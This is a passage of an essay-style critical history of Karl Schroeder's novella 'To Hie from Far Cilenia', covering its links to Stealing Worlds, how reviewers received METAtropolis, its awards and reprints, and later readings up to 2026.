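Weimer thought the worlds Sura enters feel like "more developed and thought-out versions" of those in the Gennady stories. He kept thinking of Gennady during a sequence where she has to track the game and the real ground at once, and wondered whether the two characters live in the same world. In *The Suicide of Our Troubles*, a note on his 2020 story of that name, Schroeder does link that story to *Stealing Worlds*, saying that both happen in the same city at the same time.

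The largest difference is why people enter. Gennady puts on the glasses for a case and can go home afterward, so he can admire Oversatch without finding out who pays for it. Sura has no safe home to return to and has to learn how the games can support her, which gives Schroeder a reason to explain the wages, errands and digital keys.

The later book also shows more of what can go wrong when people write their own rules. Its white supremacists have an overlay called the America game, in which the South won the Civil War, no other countries exist and players hunt for traitors. They can remove their neighbours from view with the same software that lets Sura become a countess. A smart contract would not help, since it would enforce any rule, including a cruel one.

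Oversatch relies on Sweden to run the hospitals and mend the roads, while the games in *Stealing Worlds* eventually take over such work. Schroeder has also tried to put some of these ideas into practice. Markwell describes Viv Games, a project in which Schroeder and others want to use virtual worlds to solve real problems rather than escape them. In 2022 Schroeder was also working with a group of technologists to build real deodands.

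Schroeder has been less sure about the glasses. In early 2019, a few months before the novel came out, he told an interviewer that he doubted augmented reality "more and more" as it became practical, and that spreading screens across the physical world might be "a terrible idea". By 2022 he was again looking forward to glasses that worked, though his examples were modest, such as finding a nearby shop or the way back to the airport. He had more regrets about the digital keys. Non-fungible tokens, or NFTs, are unique entries on a blockchain that can stand for a particular object, much like the key to the Coke can. Markwell reports that Schroeder was dismayed to have published a hopeful book about them just before speculators made them notorious by trying to sell ugly pictures for billions.

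## How reviewers received the novella

Most reviewers liked "To Hie from Far Cilenia", and several thought it the best story in the anthology *METAtropolis*. In the week Audible released the book, Scott D. Danielson of SFFaudio, a site about science fiction audiobooks, called the novella "idea-rich, action-packed". John Joseph Adams, an anthology editor who reviewed the book for Tor.com, thought it the most inventive of the five stories and "full of gosh-wow sensawunda", using science fiction fans' spelling of "sense of wonder". In his post about the first reviews, Schroeder said he had had "literally no idea how my story was going to be received", and he signed off with "Hey Mom, I made some sensawunda!"

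### Were the ideas new?

Ball thought only Schroeder's story was "truly mind-bending". Richard Dansky of Green Man Review called it "jaw-droppingly ambitious", and Stefan Raets, who reviewed the print edition for Fantasy Literature, gave it four stars and called it "a sizzling mind-bender".

The reviewer at Steelypips, writing in June 2009, was much less impressed. Scalzi, who introduces each story on the recording, had promised mind-blowing ideas in this one. The reviewer had not kept up with hard science fiction, but still recognised the story's overlays, internet nations and people who ride other people as "part of the recent-ish toolbox for the genre".

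One listener on Audible's page for the anthology described Schroeder's story as a cross between Neal Stephenson's *The Diamond Age* (1995) and William Gibson's *Spook Country* (2007), with some of Stephenson's fascination with currency added. The listener loved both writers and thought Audible had "saved the best for last". There is a good deal of truth in the comparison. In *The Diamond Age*, people belong to nations scattered around the world, and in *Spook Country*, artists place virtual sculptures in real streets. Vernor Vinge's *Rainbows End* (2006) also has whole communities of fans who share an overlay.

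The cyranoids seem to have surprised people more than the overlays did. Raets cited them, with an exclamation mark, as his example of the story's "stunning ideas", and Kat Hooper, the other reviewer at Fantasy Literature, was fascinated by the autistic one. Rob H. Bedford, in SFFWorld's *METAtropolis by John Scalzi* (2009), gives his name as Danail and observes that he is rather like two characters in one body because his words aren't his own. Milgram's idea of the cyranoid was also three decades old by then, though it was less familiar than virtual worlds.

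The Steelypips reviewer was probably right about the separate parts, but the novella's originality is more in how Schroeder combines them. An overlay gives Oversatch a place to exist, and cyranoids let its residents act in places where they aren't physically present.

### Does anything happen?

Danielson's "action-packed" story is also the one in which, according to Steelypips, "nothing happened". Both reviewers had listened to the same recording.

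The Steelypips reviewer and Dansky seem to have judged the novella by different standards. The Steelypips reviewer was following the investigation, and found that Gennady and his companion took hardly any steps towards finding the plutonium or the missing son. Dansky, who wrote for video games including the Tom Clancy series, was happy to see the investigation fade. He called missing nuclear material "the hoariest of espionage plots", admired how far Schroeder moves away from it, and found the result "stunningly well executed".

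Other reviewers' opinions fell between these two. Bedford called the plutonium a MacGuffin, a film term for an object that matters mainly because everyone is chasing it. He read the story as a travelogue through several cities, each partly real and partly virtual. It confused him at first but gradually made sense once Cilenia emerged as a legendary refuge like Cibola, the rich cities that Spanish explorers hoped to find in North America. Raets liked the story very much but thought the ending "rattles a bit".

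Steven H Silver, who reviewed the 2009 print edition on his own website, thought the clues to the plutonium led from the virtual world to the real one in a much less satisfying way than the clues to the son. He also complained that Schroeder never quite explains how virtual events can affect physical objects so directly. People carry the parcels and build the trick doors, which is part of the explanation, but Schroeder may not have made this clear enough if a careful reader could miss it.

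PopMatters' *According to ‘Metatropolis’ the Future is Simultaneously Doomed and Infinitely Redeemable*, which gave the anthology six out of ten, made much the same complaint about the whole book. Its reviewer felt guided through a "conceptual space rather than being told a story", but did not entirely mind because the cities were interesting enough to take the place of a hero. That description also fits the novella, whose admirers mostly praised Oversatch and the cyranoids. Few had much praise for the detective work.

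### Listening and reading

The Steelypips reviewer conceded that the story might be better in print, where a reader can skim the exposition. Silver also preferred print, because he thought all five stories, especially Lake's and Schroeder's, worked far better where a reader could easily go back and re-read. A listener has to use the controls to skip or replay a passage, and a story that has to explain games, overlays and riders gives people many reasons to do both.

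Even so, the audio format can't explain all of the disagreement. Danielson, Adams and Hooper all listened to the novella and enjoyed it. The one story Adams found too dense to follow easily by ear was Lake's, not Schroeder's. Silver and Raets, who read the text, still had doubts about how the plot turns out. The Steelypips reviewer would have found the novella less tedious in print, but Gennady would still have lacked a method.

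Hearing little of the other four stories may also have affected the Steelypips reviewer's response. The reviewer gave up on Lake's and Buckell's stories, did not try Bear's or Scalzi's, and finished only the novella. Schroeder had guessed that his story worked because the other four anchored the world. Without much of that background, the virtual countries would seem more arbitrary, though this has little bearing on the complaint about the search.

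### Motives and maternal feelings

In January 2009 the critic Farah Mendlesohn reviewed the anthology for Strange Horizons and wrote, "Men, it seems, have motives. Women have maternal feelings." The Steelypips review quotes the line and applies it to Schroeder's novella, where Gennady is on a case and the woman with him is looking for her son.

The remark fits more than one story in the book. The heroine of Bear's story is hiding from her gangster husband and trying to keep her stepdaughter away from him. Buckell's hero, by contrast, wants his pay and then revenge on the employer who cheated him, and Scalzi's needs a job.

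Mendlesohn's point was about which reasons writers think of giving to women, and Schroeder could have had the mother hunt for plutonium and given Gennady the missing son. One could reply that the mother has the better motive, since Gennady is only doing a job and she has a personal reason to enter the games and stay in them. Bedford, who gives her name as Miranda, also calls her a gamer, so she brings some knowledge of her own. But this doesn't really answer Mendlesohn's point. Schroeder did later write a woman with a wider range of motives, Sura Neelin in *Stealing Worlds*.

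### The odd story out

Ball and Dansky both noticed that the novella leaves behind the physical cities of the other four stories. Ball welcomed the change because he was getting tired of those cities. He felt that the authors' political sympathies sometimes came close to overwhelming the fiction, and he detected "a giddiness in their descriptions of capitalist collapse". He found that by the fifth story the shared idea "had started to feel restricting", and he thought Schroeder opened it up again.

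Hooper had a similar experience. She was tired of hearing about carbon loads and zero footprints well before the end of the recording, and really enjoyed only about half of the collection, beginning with Scalzi's comedy. Schroeder's story, which came next, made her think harder than the others had, and she thought its future was the likeliest of the five.

Dansky thought the story's one possible fault was its leap from cities to nations, but he still found it "a satisfying and appropriate closer". Danielson likewise called it "a perfect cap" that took the book in a completely different direction. The story's place at the end probably helped, because listeners had already heard the stories about cities.

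Gizmodo's reviewer saw the novella as fitting with the rest of the book, which the review described as being about people who build unconventional social networks. In Buckell's story they do it through tiny freelance tasks, which the characters call "turking", and in Schroeder's through riding. The PopMatters review calls the novella the only story that crosses over with the others to any real extent. On this reading, Schroeder took an idea the group already shared and went further with it than anyone else.

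Reviewers also disagreed about how much the stories needed one another. Publishers Weekly, quoted by Audible, said that each "shines on its own". Elitist Book Reviews (2009) thought that each could be considered average by itself but that the book was far better than its parts. It listed Schroeder's "look at the evolution of networking and gaming theory" among the deeper ideas, and advised anyone who found the stories preachy to stop thinking so hard.

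### Awards and reprints

The anthology *METAtropolis* was nominated for a Hugo in 2009 for Best Dramatic Presentation, Long Form, a category mostly for films. It competed with *The Dark Knight*, *Iron Man*, *Hellboy II* and *WALL-E*, which won. According to File 770, no audiobook had been nominated before. The last audio production to reach the ballot in a dramatic category was the BBC radio version of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which lost to *Superman* in 1979. "To Hie from Far Cilenia" was not a finalist for the separate Hugo for novellas.

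*METAtropolis* was also a finalist for a 2009 Audie, the audiobook industry's award, in the original work category. The magazine AudioFile praised all five narrators, but it praised Alessandro Juliani, who read Scalzi's story, the most.

On its page for *Laika's Ghost*, FriesenPress says that one story in the collection won an Audie and another was nominated for a Hugo, without naming either. The stories are almost certainly "Deodand" and "To Hie from Far Cilenia", respectively, but the honours went to the anthologies in which they appeared.

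The clearest recognition of the novella itself came in 2013, when Hartwell and Nielsen Hayden chose it, without the rest of *METAtropolis*, for *Twenty-First Century Science Fiction*. They were choosing from more than a decade of work by many writers. Fantasy Literature's review of the anthology called 32 of its 34 stories excellent, including Schroeder's. The reviewer was tempted to skim only one piece, by Catherynne M. Valente, so the exposition that had been too much for a listener in 2009 evidently gave this reader no trouble in print.

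### Later readings

Adams named Schroeder's and Scalzi's stories as the standouts in 2008, calling Scalzi's "the most accessible and fun". Later readers have tended to choose between them, depending largely on whether they prefer a story about a funny young man and some pigs or one about a new kind of country. Raets gave Scalzi's story one star, while The BiblioSanctum's *Audiobook Review* (2013) reports truly enjoying only Scalzi's.

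The Frumious Consortium reviewed *METAtropolis* in July 2025, after the reviewer had left the paperback unread for ten years. The reviewer suggests that the "late teens is an awkward age for science fiction", because a book is no longer new and not yet a classic. The reviewer thinks the book has aged reasonably well and that Scalzi's story holds up best. Scalzi uses loosely plausible technology and concentrates on what his characters do to each other. The novella is at a disadvantage by that standard, since so much of it is about how the technology works.

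But the same review also makes the novella look more original than it had in 2009, sixteen years before. The Steelypips reviewer had compared it with earlier work and found little that was new. Its worlds within worlds reminded the later reviewer of Nick Harkaway's *Gnomon* and Dave Hutchinson's Fractured Europe novels, in which Europe has broken into tiny states with another country hidden alongside them. Both were "published much later", and Schroeder's version seemed more compact to the reviewer.

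After *Laika's Ghost* was published in 2026, reviewers could also read the story as an episode in Gennady's life. Kirkus Reviews describes him as "not your typical hero", an unassuming engineer who would rather be in a lecture hall or at a reactor, but whose work takes him to abandoned mines, oil fields, bureaucratic offices and makeshift launch sites. Alongside these settings, Oversatch is one more strange place where he has to do his job. The reviewers of 2008 and 2009 had been interested mainly in Oversatch itself and had said rather little about him.
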